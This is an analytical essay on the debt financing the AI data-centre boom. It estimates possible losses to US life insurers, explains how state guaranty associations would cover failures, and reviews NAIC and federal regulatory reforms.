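Seven big technology companies have committed to more than $3 trillion of unstarted leases, take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees, according to a Federal Reserve count reported in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Revenue is disappointing at OpenAI, but not at Anthropic or the big cloud divisions. Competition could make it disappointing there too. Chicago Booth notes that in July 2026 a Chinese laboratory released a free model that performed almost as well as the leading American ones. Even then, the payments are spread over many years, and OpenAI has enough cash for almost three years.

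No large tenant has left or stopped paying so far. Most couldn't leave quickly, and Meta can't leave Hyperion until 2033. The ECB expects that if earnings disappoint, the hyperscalers would gradually have to recognise the debt on their own balance sheets, and their credit ratings would suffer. Lichtenberg compares this with December 2007, when Citigroup said it would take on $49 billion of assets from investment vehicles that it had kept off its books. But Citigroup was a bank, and a bank can run out of money in days if its lenders lose confidence, whereas Meta could pay for several bad years out of its advertising profits.

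If tenants started to fail, their chips and buildings would almost certainly lose value together, because the same weak demand would cause both. Some guarantees would weaken as well. Hepp points out that Broadcom's credit depends on building AI chips, so its guarantee to Anthropic's lenders is weakest when they are most likely to need it. The companies that insured mortgage securities before 2008 had the same problem.

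*The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026) describes how this could become self-reinforcing. Long-term computing contracts raise the value of the companies that sign them, which lets those companies borrow more to build more data centres. If investors stop believing that customers will honour the contracts, the companies lose value, borrow and build less, and find it harder to refinance old loans, even before anyone breaks a contract.

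It is less clear that the losses would fall on investors that have borrowed heavily or could face sudden withdrawals. American private credit funds have borrowed relatively little, with average leverage of around 30%. Life insurers owe customers and lenders most of the money they invest, but much of it can't be withdrawn quickly.

Some investors also have money to buy debt that others need to sell. In late 2025, private credit funds worldwide had about €508 billion that investors had promised but the funds hadn't yet lent, compared with €1,131 billion already invested. Brill says his team at Invesco is holding money back to buy AI debt as it gets cheaper. Buyers like this limit how far prices fall, but prices may still end up well below what a seller paid. If these buyers all wait for a lower price, an insurer that needs cash within days can't sell to them.

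Public support is the hardest factor to predict. The Federal Reserve was able to cut interest rates steeply during the telecoms bust. In November 2026, however, the ECB reported that major central banks were tightening policy because energy prices had pushed up inflation. They might hesitate to cut rates just because AI investors were losing money. But a central bank can lend to troubled institutions without cutting rates for everyone, as the Federal Reserve did when it lent to AIG. Bivens thinks such measures prevented most of the potential financial damage in 2008.

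Weak revenue, failing tenants and falling collateral values would probably arrive together, so treating them as independent risks would be a mistake. Whether they caused a crisis would depend on who held the debt, who was willing to buy it and how quickly the authorities acted.

### The ECB's stress test

ECB economists have estimated what a severe shock to private credit would do to European institutions. The scenario in Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Stress in global private credit markets and its implications for euro area financial stability*, adds losses in three stages:

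1. Lenders face defaults on 10% of ordinary private credit and lose half of the money in default. For software companies, the default rate is 30% and lenders lose 80%.
2. Software companies that borrowed through junk bonds and leveraged loans (loans that banks arrange for heavily indebted companies) default at the same 30% rate.
3. Investors panic. Share prices fall by 30% and junk bonds by 25%.

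Direct losses would be small. Euro-area insurers hold about €211 billion of private credit, or 2.3% of their assets. On the ECB's assumptions, they would lose 5% of their ordinary loans (10% × 50%) and 24% of their software loans (30% × 80%). First-stage losses would therefore be between €11 billion and €51 billion, or at most about 0.6% of their assets, depending on how much of the money went to software companies.

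The ECB found that the panic stage caused by far the largest losses. A pension fund with a fifth of its money in shares would lose 6% of its assets if shares fell by 30%, even if it had never made a private loan. In the ECB's analysis, insurers lost the most money, and pension funds lost the most relative to their assets. Banks never lost more than 1.3% of their equity, because they have lent little to private credit funds and the funds' investors take losses first.

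But the economists assumed the panic, so the test doesn't show how likely a wave of private credit defaults is to cause a 30% fall in shares. It does show that an insurer can judge every loan correctly and still lose heavily because other investors are frightened.

The ECB designed the scenario around software companies, and it fits data centres poorly. It holds the price of investment-grade bonds constant, although those bonds are the largest measurable part of AI debt. *Scenario Analysis* (2026), by MSCI, a company that sells indices and risk models to investors, covers some of this gap. It compares a crisis that starts in private credit with one that starts when investors lose confidence in hyperscalers' debt. Both scenarios combine a weak economy with high inflation and produce portfolio losses of about 11%. In the hyperscaler scenario, the losses come mainly from shares and investment-grade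 bonds, so avoiding private credit wouldn't protect an investor.

Cera and colleagues think insurers and pension funds could wait for prices to recover, since their customers can't all leave at once. They also compare the American private credit market, which was worth about $1.4 trillion, or 4.7% of GDP, at the end of 2024, with subprime mortgages, which came to 10.9% of GDP in 2006. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review, May 2026* (2026), which included the test, concluded that private markets were not in themselves a systemic concern for the euro area.

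The economists add that this could change if private credit pays for much of the AI boom. By one market estimate, private credit could supply up to 30% of the $3 trillion that data centres are expected to need. That would be $900 billion, almost two-thirds of the size of the American private credit market in 2024.

### What if 30% of the debt defaults?

By a similar calculation, American life insurers would lose D × p × (1 − R) × s, where D is the total AI debt, p is the share that defaults, R is the share of the defaulted debt that lenders recover, and s is the share of the total debt that insurers own.

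If 30% of the roughly $1 trillion of AI debt defaulted and lenders recovered half of the defaulted debt, the total loss would be $150 billion. If life insurers own 15–40% of the AI debt, they would lose about $22–60 billion, or 4–11% of their $540.7 billion surplus.

A 30% default rate is a harsh assumption. About half of the debt is hyperscalers' own bonds. If no hyperscaler defaulted, more than half of the other $545 billion or so of project loans, private credit, securitisations and chip loans would have to default to reach $300 billion, including some debt on data centres with strong tenants. Hepp's own stress test gives a somewhat smaller loss of $60–140 billion, even though AI-linked shares lose $10–14 trillion in it.

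The next table starts from a default rate of 30%, a recovery rate of 50% and an insurers' share of 25%, which together give a loss of $37.5 billion. Each row changes only one of these assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Range | Insurers' loss | Share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default rate | 10% to 60% | $12.5–75 billion | 2–14% |
| Insurers' share of the debt | 15% to 40% | $22.5–60 billion | 4–11% |
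| Recovery rate | 70% to 30% | $22.5–52.5 billion | 4–10% |

The default rate matters most because it is the most uncertain. Nobody has seen these borrowers in a slump, and a few large tenants could change the rate a lot. A rate of 60% would mean that at least one hyperscaler had failed, because the rest of the debt is less than 60% of the total. With the worst figure in every row, insurers would lose $168 billion, or 31% of their surplus, but the industry as a whole would survive.

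Even if the industry as a whole could absorb the losses, individual insurers might not, because the debt isn't spread evenly. Ten insurers own 44% of the industry's hard-to-sell bonds. Suppose they also own 44% of insurers' AI debt and have 24% of the industry's surplus, in line with their share of all its bonds. A $37.5 billion loss would then cost them 13% of their surplus and other insurers 5% of theirs. If the ten owned 80% of insurers' AI debt, they would lose 23% and the others less than 2%.

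Having many loans that depend on one tenant is even more dangerous. If 30% of its borrowers default and it recovers half of what they owe, the insurer with an $8 billion surplus and $8.4 billion of data-centre debt loses $1.3 billion, or 16% of its surplus. If all the loans depend on one tenant and that tenant fails, the insurer loses $4.2 billion at the same recovery rate, more than half of its surplus. Either outcome could occur with the same $150 billion loss across the market.

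The analysis above doesn't account for a panic. A 1% fall in the value of all life insurers' investments would be $61 billion, slightly more than the top of the $22–60 billion range. Much of that loss wouldn't show in insurers' accounts unless customers or lenders forced them to sell.

### Are insurers "safe hands"?

Slok argues that the AI boom is safer than earlier ones because its lenders can wait. He says short-term bank credit and the stock market paid for most of the late-1990s technology boom, whereas pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds are now supplying money they won't need for decades. A pension fund with a 20-year horizon, he says, is a better source of finance for a data centre that will last 20 years than a bank deposit that someone can withdraw overnight. If AI disappoints, he expects a slower and more orderly correction than in earlier technology busts. He also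 cites research by Coppola, which found that insurers are "safe hands" that help stabilise prices in downturns.

Slok's basic point is right, though he has an obvious interest in the conclusion because he works for Apollo, which owns Athene and arranges many of these loans. Hyperion's bondholders can't demand their money before it is due, whereas Jay Cooke's depositors could demand theirs in 1873 while his railway was half built.

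The 20-year life applies to the building, but not to the equipment, which makes up most of the cost. Slok also says that data-centre debt with a hyperscaler's guarantee carries the same risk as the hyperscaler's own bonds, with the added protection of collateral. S&P and investors seem to see more risk, since S&P rated Hyperion's bonds lower than Meta's own and investors demanded more interest on them.

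The more serious problem is that insurers also borrow. They owe roughly $300 billion on notes backed by funding agreements and $178 billion to the Federal Home Loan Banks. Together that is about $478 billion, or 88% of the industry's surplus. The lenders can refuse to renew this debt, and pension funds usually have no comparable borrowing.

If a quarter of this debt came due in one year and nobody would renew it, insurers would have to find about $120 billion. They paid out $488 billion in surrenders in 2025 without much trouble, and this would add about a quarter to that at a bad time. The industry could probably cover it with premiums and maturing bonds. An insurer that relied heavily on funding agreements and had put the money into data centres would be in a much worse position. General American failed in much the same way, although its lenders could demand repayment at a week's notice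 and today's usually have to wait for a fixed date.

Insurers are therefore safer holders of data-centre debt than a bank with nervous depositors, but less safe than a pension fund with no debts. Coppola's finding is most reassuring when losses start outside insurers' own investments, because an insurer that has just lost a third of its surplus on data centres may not be able to buy assets that others are selling.

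### Moderate risk or credit crisis?

*Financing the AI boom*, a BIS paper from January 2026, judged that the risks appeared moderate, partly because the boom was still fairly small. By mid-2025, American spending on data centres and chip factories had reached about 1% of GDP, similar to the shale oil boom of the mid-2010s and half the size of the rise in IT investment during the dot-com boom. Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s was more than five times as large relative to its economy. Private credit funds had lent over $200 billion to AI companies, but these loans made up only about 5% of the average fund.

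The spending comparison is out of date, because four hyperscalers alone now plan to spend a little over 2% of GDP in a year. The finding about the average fund will probably hold for longer, although it may not apply to funds that specialise in AI.

The BIS economists also found that private credit funds charged AI companies 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate, almost the same as the 6.1 points they charged other borrowers. Shareholders, meanwhile, were paying prices that only made sense if AI companies became extraordinarily profitable. The economists concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating the profits. But lenders and shareholders could both be right, because a company can have an unusually good chance of enormous profits and an ordinary chance of going bankrupt. Lenders don't share in those profits, so they should care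 mainly about the chance of bankruptcy.

Schmedders is the most worried of these writers. He warns that if the technology giants cut their spending plans, lenders might refuse to finance new projects or refinance old ones. That could cause a credit crisis even if none of the companies defaulted.

Schmedders and Slok disagree less than they seem to, because Slok is mainly discussing existing loans and Schmedders is largely discussing future ones. An insurer that can't get out of a 20-year bond can still refuse to buy another. Long-term lenders may therefore prevent a run on finished data centres without helping a developer whose construction loan is due soon.

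I expect Schmedders's version would hurt AI companies first. It would become a general financial crisis only if it also stopped lenders from financing businesses unrelated to AI.

### What the autumn sell-off showed about credit

The autumn of 2026 was a partial test of this. Bond investors had become wary of AI companies before shares fell. In September, they were bidding eagerly for the bonds of banks and industrial companies but treating AI-related bonds with caution, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026). Companies still kept selling AI-related bonds. By late October, corporate bond sales had broken a record from the pandemic, according to Ehsan's *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* (2026).

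AI shares then did badly in November, despite a rally at the end of the month, but companies could still sell bonds. On 30 November, Brill put the average spread on investment-grade bonds, the extra interest they pay over government bonds, at a little under 0.8 percentage points. He saw no effect on the broader market from the new AI debt.

Lenders have become stricter with data centres. Brill says they now want faster repayment, stronger leases and more collateral, and prefer finished buildings to construction sites. This makes new loans safer, but it also makes it harder for developers to borrow before they have a building.

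Oracle has been the main exception. On 4 December its shares fell 7.8% after reports that OpenAI, its most important customer for new data centres, had missed a quarterly revenue goal by nearly 20%. According to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, the yield on Oracle's 2031 bonds reached 8.47%. This is almost the same as the 8.5% on the riskiest part of Anthropic's chip debt, which Broadcom does not guarantee.

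The cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default for five years also reached a record 3.85% of the insured amount per year. If lenders would recover 40% of what they are owed after a default, that price implies a default chance of about 6.4% a year (3.85% ÷ 60%), or 27% over five years. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of the insurance also charge for taking the risk.

S&P now rates Oracle BBB−, one step above junk and one step lower than in February. It rated the debt of a data centre leased to Meta one step below Meta itself. If it did the same for a data centre leased to Oracle, that project's debt would already be junk.

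Sing Tao Daily reported a broad sell-off in other AI-related corporate bonds on the same day. It said investors were worried less about Oracle's sales over the next 12 months than about its target of $225 billion in 2030. The 2030 target matters more to lenders whose loans run for 20 years.

Models of default risk can miss this kind of difference between companies. Allianz's *The (A)iceberg beneath tech debt* estimates that a 10% fall in technology companies' shares, together with more volatile prices and 50% more debt, would add only about 0.2 percentage points to their average spread. That would reduce the value of a new 20-year bond paying 6% by about 2%. Allianz considers defaults a remote risk and expects investors to lose money mainly through wider spreads. This seems right for Amazon or Microsoft, but the average is a poor guide to Oracle's risk.

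So far, AI companies have lost trillions of dollars of market value, but other businesses can still borrow. That is evidence that a share-price crash alone would not cause a credit crisis. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if a large tenant stopped paying, because none has.

A downgrade of Oracle to junk would be a harder test. Many bond funds can own only investment-grade debt, so some would have to sell their Oracle bonds, and insurers would have to hold more capital against the ones they kept. If junk-bond investors bought the debt at a modest discount and Meta's and Amazon's spreads barely moved, the trouble would look specific to Oracle. If buyers disappeared and healthy companies outside AI couldn't sell bonds either, it would look much more like the start of a financial crisis.

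## Who would bear insurers' losses, and what are regulators doing?

If an insurer lost more than its surplus on data-centre debt, it would owe its customers more than it owned. No federal fund would make up the difference. American states regulate insurers, and each has a guaranty association that protects a failed insurer's customers and charges other insurers for the cost.

### Who loses first?

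A failed insurer doesn't go through ordinary bankruptcy. Its state regulator takes control and, if nobody can rescue the company, asks a court to liquidate it. The losses then fall in this order:

1. Shareholders lose their whole investment. They can usually refuse to add more money, as PHL Variable's private equity backer did.
2. Suppliers, bondholders and other ordinary creditors get nothing until the insurer has paid its policyholders in full.
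3. Policyholders share the remaining assets.
4. Guaranty associations cover policyholders' remaining losses, up to a limit.

Suppose the insurer with $100 billion of assets and $92 billion of liabilities loses $12 billion. Its shareholders lose $8 billion and its policyholders are $4 billion short, so its remaining assets cover about 96 cents of each dollar it owes.

An insurer's borrowing can increase its customers' losses. Federal Home Loan Banks can take the mortgages that secure their advances before anyone else gets paid. In many states, investors in funding agreements rank equally with annuity customers, although guaranty associations generally don't protect those investors.

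### A $400,000 annuity

Coverage limits vary by state. They are typically at most $300,000, and policyholders may wait years for their money, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *Private Equity's Life Insurance Gambit* (2023). The usual limit for an annuity is $250,000 for each customer of a failed insurer.

Suppose the retired teacher has a $400,000 annuity. The association protects $250,000 of it. She has a claim on the failed insurer's assets for the other $150,000, and how much of that she recovers depends on what those assets are worth.

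| Assets per dollar owed | Paid on the other $150,000 | Total she receives | Her loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 cents | $144,000 | $394,000 | $6,000 |
| 80 cents | $120,000 | $370,000 | $30,000 |
| 62 cents (as at PHL Variable) | $93,000 | $343,000 | $57,000 |

She would have had full cover if she had held $200,000 at each of two insurers. She may not have known this, because states generally forbid insurers and agents to use the guarantee as a selling point.

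### Who pays the guaranty associations?

The associations mostly collect money after an insurer fails. They charge the surviving insurers in proportion to the premiums each collects in the state, usually up to 2% of its average yearly premiums.

The surrender figures in the NAIC's dashboard imply that life insurers collected about $800 billion of premiums in 2025. The most that state associations could charge insurers nationally would then be about $16 billion a year. The real limit is lower, because some premiums don't count and one state's association can't charge insurers for business in another state.

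That is enough for PHL Variable's $2.3 billion shortfall, or for the $4 billion in the example above. But if three insurers of that size each lost 20% of their investments, they would leave a gap of $36 billion, more than two years of assessments. The associations could still cope if payments to policyholders were spread over decades, but they would have much more trouble if many customers wanted cash at once.

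Most states let insurers deduct these charges from their state premium taxes over time, often at 20% a year for five years. On that schedule, an insurer that pays $1 billion gets back $200 million a year. At a 5% interest rate, the five credits are worth $866 million on the day the insurer pays, so the state bears about 87% of the cost.

### Is a public rescue built in?

Dayen (2026) argues in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* that this system could leave the public paying for bad AI loans. He calls insurers owned by private equity firms "dumping grounds for bad loans". If one fails, the guaranty associations pay its customers, other insurers pay the associations, and the states repay those insurers through lower taxes. No legislature would have to vote for a rescue, because the tax credits are already law.

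In the law paper *Private Credit's State Backstop*, Granato and Drall (2026) argue that the state backstop for life insurers passes on more of the losses than federal deposit insurance does. Banks pay into the federal deposit insurance fund before a failure, and riskier banks pay more. Life insurers pay according to the size of their business, so a cautious insurer pays as much as a reckless one with the same premiums. A private equity firm can also collect years of management fees before an insurer it owns fails.

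Guaranty funds pay only some of a failed insurer's liabilities, not all of them, as Dayen writes. They don't cover the teacher's last $150,000 in full, and they don't protect shareholders or most lenders. The data-centre companies would still owe their debts. The system rescues savers, whereas the Federal Reserve's 2008 loan to AIG kept the company itself in business.

KBRA replies that the argument depends on a "chain of inferences that extends well beyond the evidence presented". It says that owning private credit doesn't mean an insurer is close to insolvency, and that deals within a group aren't inherently abusive. Truth on the Market's *Private Credit, Public Panic* (2026) similarly calls private credit a plausible but unproven source of risk.

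The critics are right about who would pay, because the assessments and tax credits work as they describe, but the industry has the better case that a large bill is unlikely. The associations pay nothing until an insurer has lost its whole surplus, and even a 30% default rate on AI debt would cost the industry only about 4–11% of its surplus. A public bill is therefore much more likely to come from one or two badly run insurers than from the industry as a whole.

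### What could Washington do?

The Federal Reserve couldn't legally repeat its 2008 loan to AIG. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, it can't make an emergency loan to save a single failing company or lend to an insolvent one. It can still create a lending programme for a whole group of firms if the Treasury Secretary approves and the borrowers have good collateral.

Such a programme could have helped General American, which in 1999 mainly needed time to sell its bonds. It would not have helped PHL Variable, whose assets are worth far less than its obligations. The Fed could also support the bond market, as it did in 2020, so that insurers could sell ordinary bonds without a large loss.

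The Treasury can't put public money into an insurer unless Congress provides it. Congress did so in 2008, and the insurers Hartford and Lincoln together took more than $4 billion the following year. The Treasury Secretary also chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal regulators that can place an insurer under the Fed's supervision if its failure could threaten the financial system. The council did this to AIG, Prudential and MetLife after the crisis, but none of them was still under the extra supervision by the end of 2018.

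In January 2026, Elizabeth Warren and three other Democratic senators wrote to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, about AI companies' use of "complex and opaque debt markets". The letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), said the investment appeared to exceed any realistic estimate of near-term demand. According to FindKnowDo's *Senate Democrats Demand Investigation into AI Debt Risks*, the senators wanted the council to:

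- compel private credit funds and other non-banks to hand over data;
- investigate how AI debt connects different financial firms;
- use its powers to reduce the risks before a bubble burst.

They asked Bessent to confirm by 13 February that a formal investigation had begun. In June, a Senate bill, the AI Bubble Transparency Act, proposed to collect much of the same information by law, which suggests its sponsors weren't satisfied with the information they already had.

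Bessent met state insurance commissioners on 7 May to discuss private credit and offshore reinsurance. The Treasury said they had agreed to keep discussing capital rules, private letter ratings, offshore jurisdictions and new business models. They announced no new federal rules, so the states remain in charge for now. The NAIC's president, Scott White, later said the Treasury had reaffirmed its support for state regulation, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

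### What is the NAIC checking at data centres?

In June, the Financial Times reported that the NAIC was reviewing insurers' data-centre holdings and the ratings behind them. Lucas lists three things that NAIC staff are looking at, and each could expose a different weakness:

- The tenants' credit shows how likely they are to keep paying the rent.
- Exit clauses show how long the tenant has to pay, which at Hyperion is only four years.
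- Builders' records of delays and cost overruns show how likely the data centre is to open on time. A late building earns no rent, and some tenants may be able to cancel.

These checks are sensible, especially for projects rated investment grade before they opened. But each check covers only one project, so they won't show whether many of an insurer's loans depend on the same tenant.

### How to overrule a rating agency

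The NAIC normally converts an agency's rating into a capital charge automatically. State regulators can now block a rating that they think is unreasonable. NAIC's *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (2026) sets out the process:

1. A state regulator or a member of the NAIC's staff picks out a bond whose rating looks wrong.
2. A staff committee decides whether to put the bond under review.
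3. Insurers that own the bond have 45 days to send information, and can get 45 more.
4. The staff analyse the bond and choose their own rating.
5. If the agency's rating differs by at least three notches, the staff can ask a group of state regulators to remove it.
6. The insurer and the agency can argue their case before the regulators vote.

If the regulators remove the rating, the insurer can use another agency's rating if there is one. Otherwise the NAIC's own rating sets the capital charge.

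Sources disagree about when this power began. Lucas says it took effect in January 2026, while KBRA wrote in June that the January start had been delayed. The minutes in NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force* (2026) settle the matter. The NAIC adopted the rule in November 2024 but could not use it without new software. It reported on the rule's progress at a committee meeting in July 2026, and the August minutes record that the basic system was working.

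No use of the power has come to light. This doesn't tell us much, because insurers can take 90 days to send information, and the NAIC has 45 days after a removal to publish an anonymous summary. The NAIC also expects to use the power very rarely.

The three-notch test will miss many generous ratings. If an agency rates a data-centre bond BBB− and NAIC staff think it should be BB, the difference is only two notches, so staff can't ask for the rating to be removed, even though they consider the bond junk. Evidence suggests that private ratings are one to three notches too high on average, so a large share of the errors could fall below the threshold.

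The NAIC is also working on a way to assess each rating agency as a whole. It currently accepts any agency that is registered with the US securities regulator and applies to take part. Fitch has suggested comparing each agency's past default rates with a benchmark, as European and British bank regulators do. That would catch an agency whose ratings are all slightly too high. It wouldn't help much with AI data centres yet, because almost none of their loans have had time to default.

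A cyberattack in June showed how heavily the system relies on the rating agencies. Hackers stole some data from the NAIC's computers, and several agencies stopped sending their ratings. The NAIC had to suspend rating-based assessments from 18 June. The agencies' data feeds were back by 6 August, but staff expected to spend the rest of the year clearing the backlog.

### What will insurers have to disclose?

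Insurers' reports for the end of 2026 will contain more detail about private investments. According to the NAIC, they will have to show:

- which investments are private;
- their fair value, and how far it depends on estimates instead of market prices;
- whether the borrower pays interest by adding it to the debt;
- whether the investment has a private letter rating.

The interest figures could be an early warning. If a neocloud owes $100 million at 10% and adds a year's interest to its debt instead of paying it, the insurer records $10 million of income but receives no cash. The borrower then owes $110 million. Some loans allow this from the start, but a sudden increase in interest added to debt would suggest that borrowers were running short of money.

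Insurers must also send the NAIC a report giving the rating agency's reasoning for each private rating. Amendments described in NAIC's *Private Credit* (2026) require a new report, with real analysis, within 90 days of an annual update or a rating change.

None of the new items on the NAIC's list identifies the tenant or guarantor behind a loan. Regulators will be able to see that an insurer owns $5 billion of private debt of uncertain value, but they may have to read individual contracts to learn that $3 billion of it depends on Oracle.

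### What regulators still can't see

Even information that insurers already report can be wrong. In 2026, insurers controlled by Mark Walter, the chief executive of the investment firm Guggenheim Partners, disclosed that they should have labelled more than $20 billion of loans as affiliated, meaning the borrowers had ties to the insurers' own group. Federal prosecutors are investigating. The disclosure doesn't show that the loans are bad or that they financed data centres.

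But regulators had missed the problem. Apollo's chief executive, Marc Rowan, blamed Delaware's regulators and warned that states might loosen their rules to attract insurers, according to Claims Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026). Rowan runs one of the firms that critics most want to restrain, yet he thinks the state system is too weak. In reply to Warren's questions, the NAIC cited its recent reforms as evidence that the system was adapting and said there was no "regulatory vacuum" for the federal government to fill.

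Auditors can't fill all the gaps. At the NAIC's August meeting, accountants from four large firms said they don't normally test what an insurer's investments would be worth in a slump. When an investment is hard to value, they work out a range of reasonable values and usually accept any figure inside it. If the range for a data-centre loan is $85–100 million, the insurer can report $100 million. The harder the loan is to value, the wider the range tends to be.

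If an insurer carries a bond at cost, an overvaluation matters mainly when the insurer has to decide whether the bond has permanently lost value or needs to sell it.

Federal authorities know less than the states about insurers' individual investments. The finance scholar João Gomes argues in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (Gomes, 2026) that the Fed needs better data on who holds AI debt, how much they have borrowed and when their loans come due. He thinks the Fed has studied banks and mortgages closely since 2008 but has paid too little attention to private markets. The states have much of the data on insurers, and the Fed has data on banks, but nobody has a complete list of what a given tenant owes to both.

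### Closing the offshore gap

American insurers now have to test whether the investments behind their reinsured policies would be enough if conditions got moderately worse. Early results worried regulators. Debevoise's *NAIC 2026 Summer National Meeting* (2026) reports that some offshore deals allow large reductions in the total assets behind the policies, so an insurer could need a lot of extra capital if it had to take those policies back.

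In August, the NAIC told a working group to design a capital charge for that risk by the end of 2027. An insurer would have to hold some capital before its reinsurer got into trouble, instead of finding it all afterwards. The insurer would need less capital if the reinsurer had set aside extra collateral.

The charge would apply only to reinsurance outside "reciprocal jurisdictions", places whose supervision the United States formally recognises. These include the EU, the UK and, since 2020, Bermuda. As planned, the charge would therefore fall mainly on reinsurance in places such as the Cayman Islands and leave out much of the reinsurance in Bermuda, the largest offshore market.

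Other authorities have taken their own steps:

- Bermuda tightened its capital rules for life reinsurers in 2024, including its checks on how they value long-term obligations.
- In the same year, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority told insurers to limit their exposure to individual reinsurers and to plan for taking assets back. Its 2025 stress test included the failure of a major reinsurer.
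- From January 2027, EU supervisors will be able to order insurers to strengthen their access to cash and, in exceptional cases, to suspend surrenders temporarily.

The British approach addresses the danger from data-centre debt most directly, because it makes an insurer consider which assets it would get back from its reinsurer. A reinsurer's overall capital ratio can look healthy even if the collateral for one client is mostly loans to AI companies.

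### Which reforms are worth the cost?

Higher capital charges would give insurers a larger cushion against losses, but could make borrowing more expensive. If regulators raised the charge on BBB data-centre debt by half, an insurer that keeps 4.4 times the minimum required capital would hold about $10 million against $100 million of debt, up from $6.7 million. If its shareholders wanted a 12% return on the extra capital, the borrower would have to pay about 0.4 percentage points more interest, or $4 million a year on a $1 billion loan.

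Meta could easily pay that, since it accepted a premium more than twice as large to keep Hyperion's debt off its balance sheet. A small developer might have to cancel its project. That isn't necessarily bad, because a data centre that can't afford slightly more interest may have been a poor risk for retirement savings.

A flat increase for all data centres would still be crude, because it would treat Meta's guarantee and a neocloud's short contracts alike. The NAIC's new charges for collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), which are securities backed by pools of company loans, are a better model. The NAIC lowered charges on the safest slices, raised them on the riskier ones, and added a surcharge on some very thin slices that a small loss could wipe out. It plans to look for other securities that it could treat similarly. St. Clair (2026) reports in *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of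 insurer investments* that insurers are already resisting a separate proposal for asset-backed securities.

Making private ratings public would let outsiders compare them with market prices and later defaults. But some borrowers would go to private credit funds to avoid publishing their accounts, and public ratings can still be wrong, as WorldCom's investment-grade rating and the AAA ratings on subprime securities were. Regulators could get much of the benefit by publishing each agency's record on private ratings without naming the borrowers.

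Exposure reporting looks like the most useful measure for the effort it requires. According to the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the AI Bubble Transparency Act would make banks, insurers and private credit funds report their AI-related debt and shares, followed by a public report. This would take some of lenders' staff time but wouldn't stop them from making good loans. The reports would be much more useful if lenders also had to name the tenant and guarantor, because regulators could then add up all the loans that depend on the same company.

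Better lease disclosure by hyperscalers would give lenders the same information. Each company could publish one table of its leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, with the year each payment is due. Meta already discloses its maximum loss on Hyperion in a note to its accounts, so the extra work would be small. Some companies might have to pay more to borrow once investors saw the total, but only because investors had underestimated the risk before.

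Limits on affiliated deals would reduce the conflict of interest that arises when one group makes a loan and sells it to its own insurer, but they would also disrupt some of the largest annuity sellers. Loans to affiliated funds make up about a fifth of the investments at Athene's American life group and at Global Atlantic, according to AM Best figures cited by CEPR, a left-leaning think tank. A 10% cap would force both to sell or replace about half of those loans, perhaps at a bad price.

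A milder rule would require an independent valuation of large affiliated loans. Auditors currently have no automatic duty to bring in a specialist for such loans. Any such rule would work only if insurers labelled the loans correctly, which Walter's insurers did not do.

Granato and Drall propose going further, by charging insurers for risk before any failure and making their affiliated groups bear losses after one. This would directly address Dayen's complaint, since the firm that earned the fees would also pay for the failure. It would probably make annuities a little more expensive and discourage some investors from owning insurers. Regulators would also have to measure the risk accurately, which is what they currently find hardest.

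The usual objection to all these rules is that they would push lending to firms with less supervision. Whether that is a problem depends on who ends up holding the debt. If a pension fund that hasn't borrowed buys a data-centre bond that an insurer would otherwise have bought, the financial system probably becomes safer, even though the pension fund faces fewer capital rules. But if an insurer moves the bond to a reinsurer in the Cayman Islands, American policyholders still depend on the bond, and their regulator can see less. Higher charges at home therefore need to come with the offshore charge, which should preferably cover Bermuda.

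Jonathan Dixon, who heads the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, warns that insurers could pull back from lending when credit conditions worsen, which "could severely restrict credit supply", as GlobalCapital's *Life insurers' love of private assets risks sudden shocks* reports. Suddenly raising capital charges during an AI slump could make the pullback worse. Regulators could avoid much of the damage by applying higher charges to new purchases first, while most borrowers can still find another lender.
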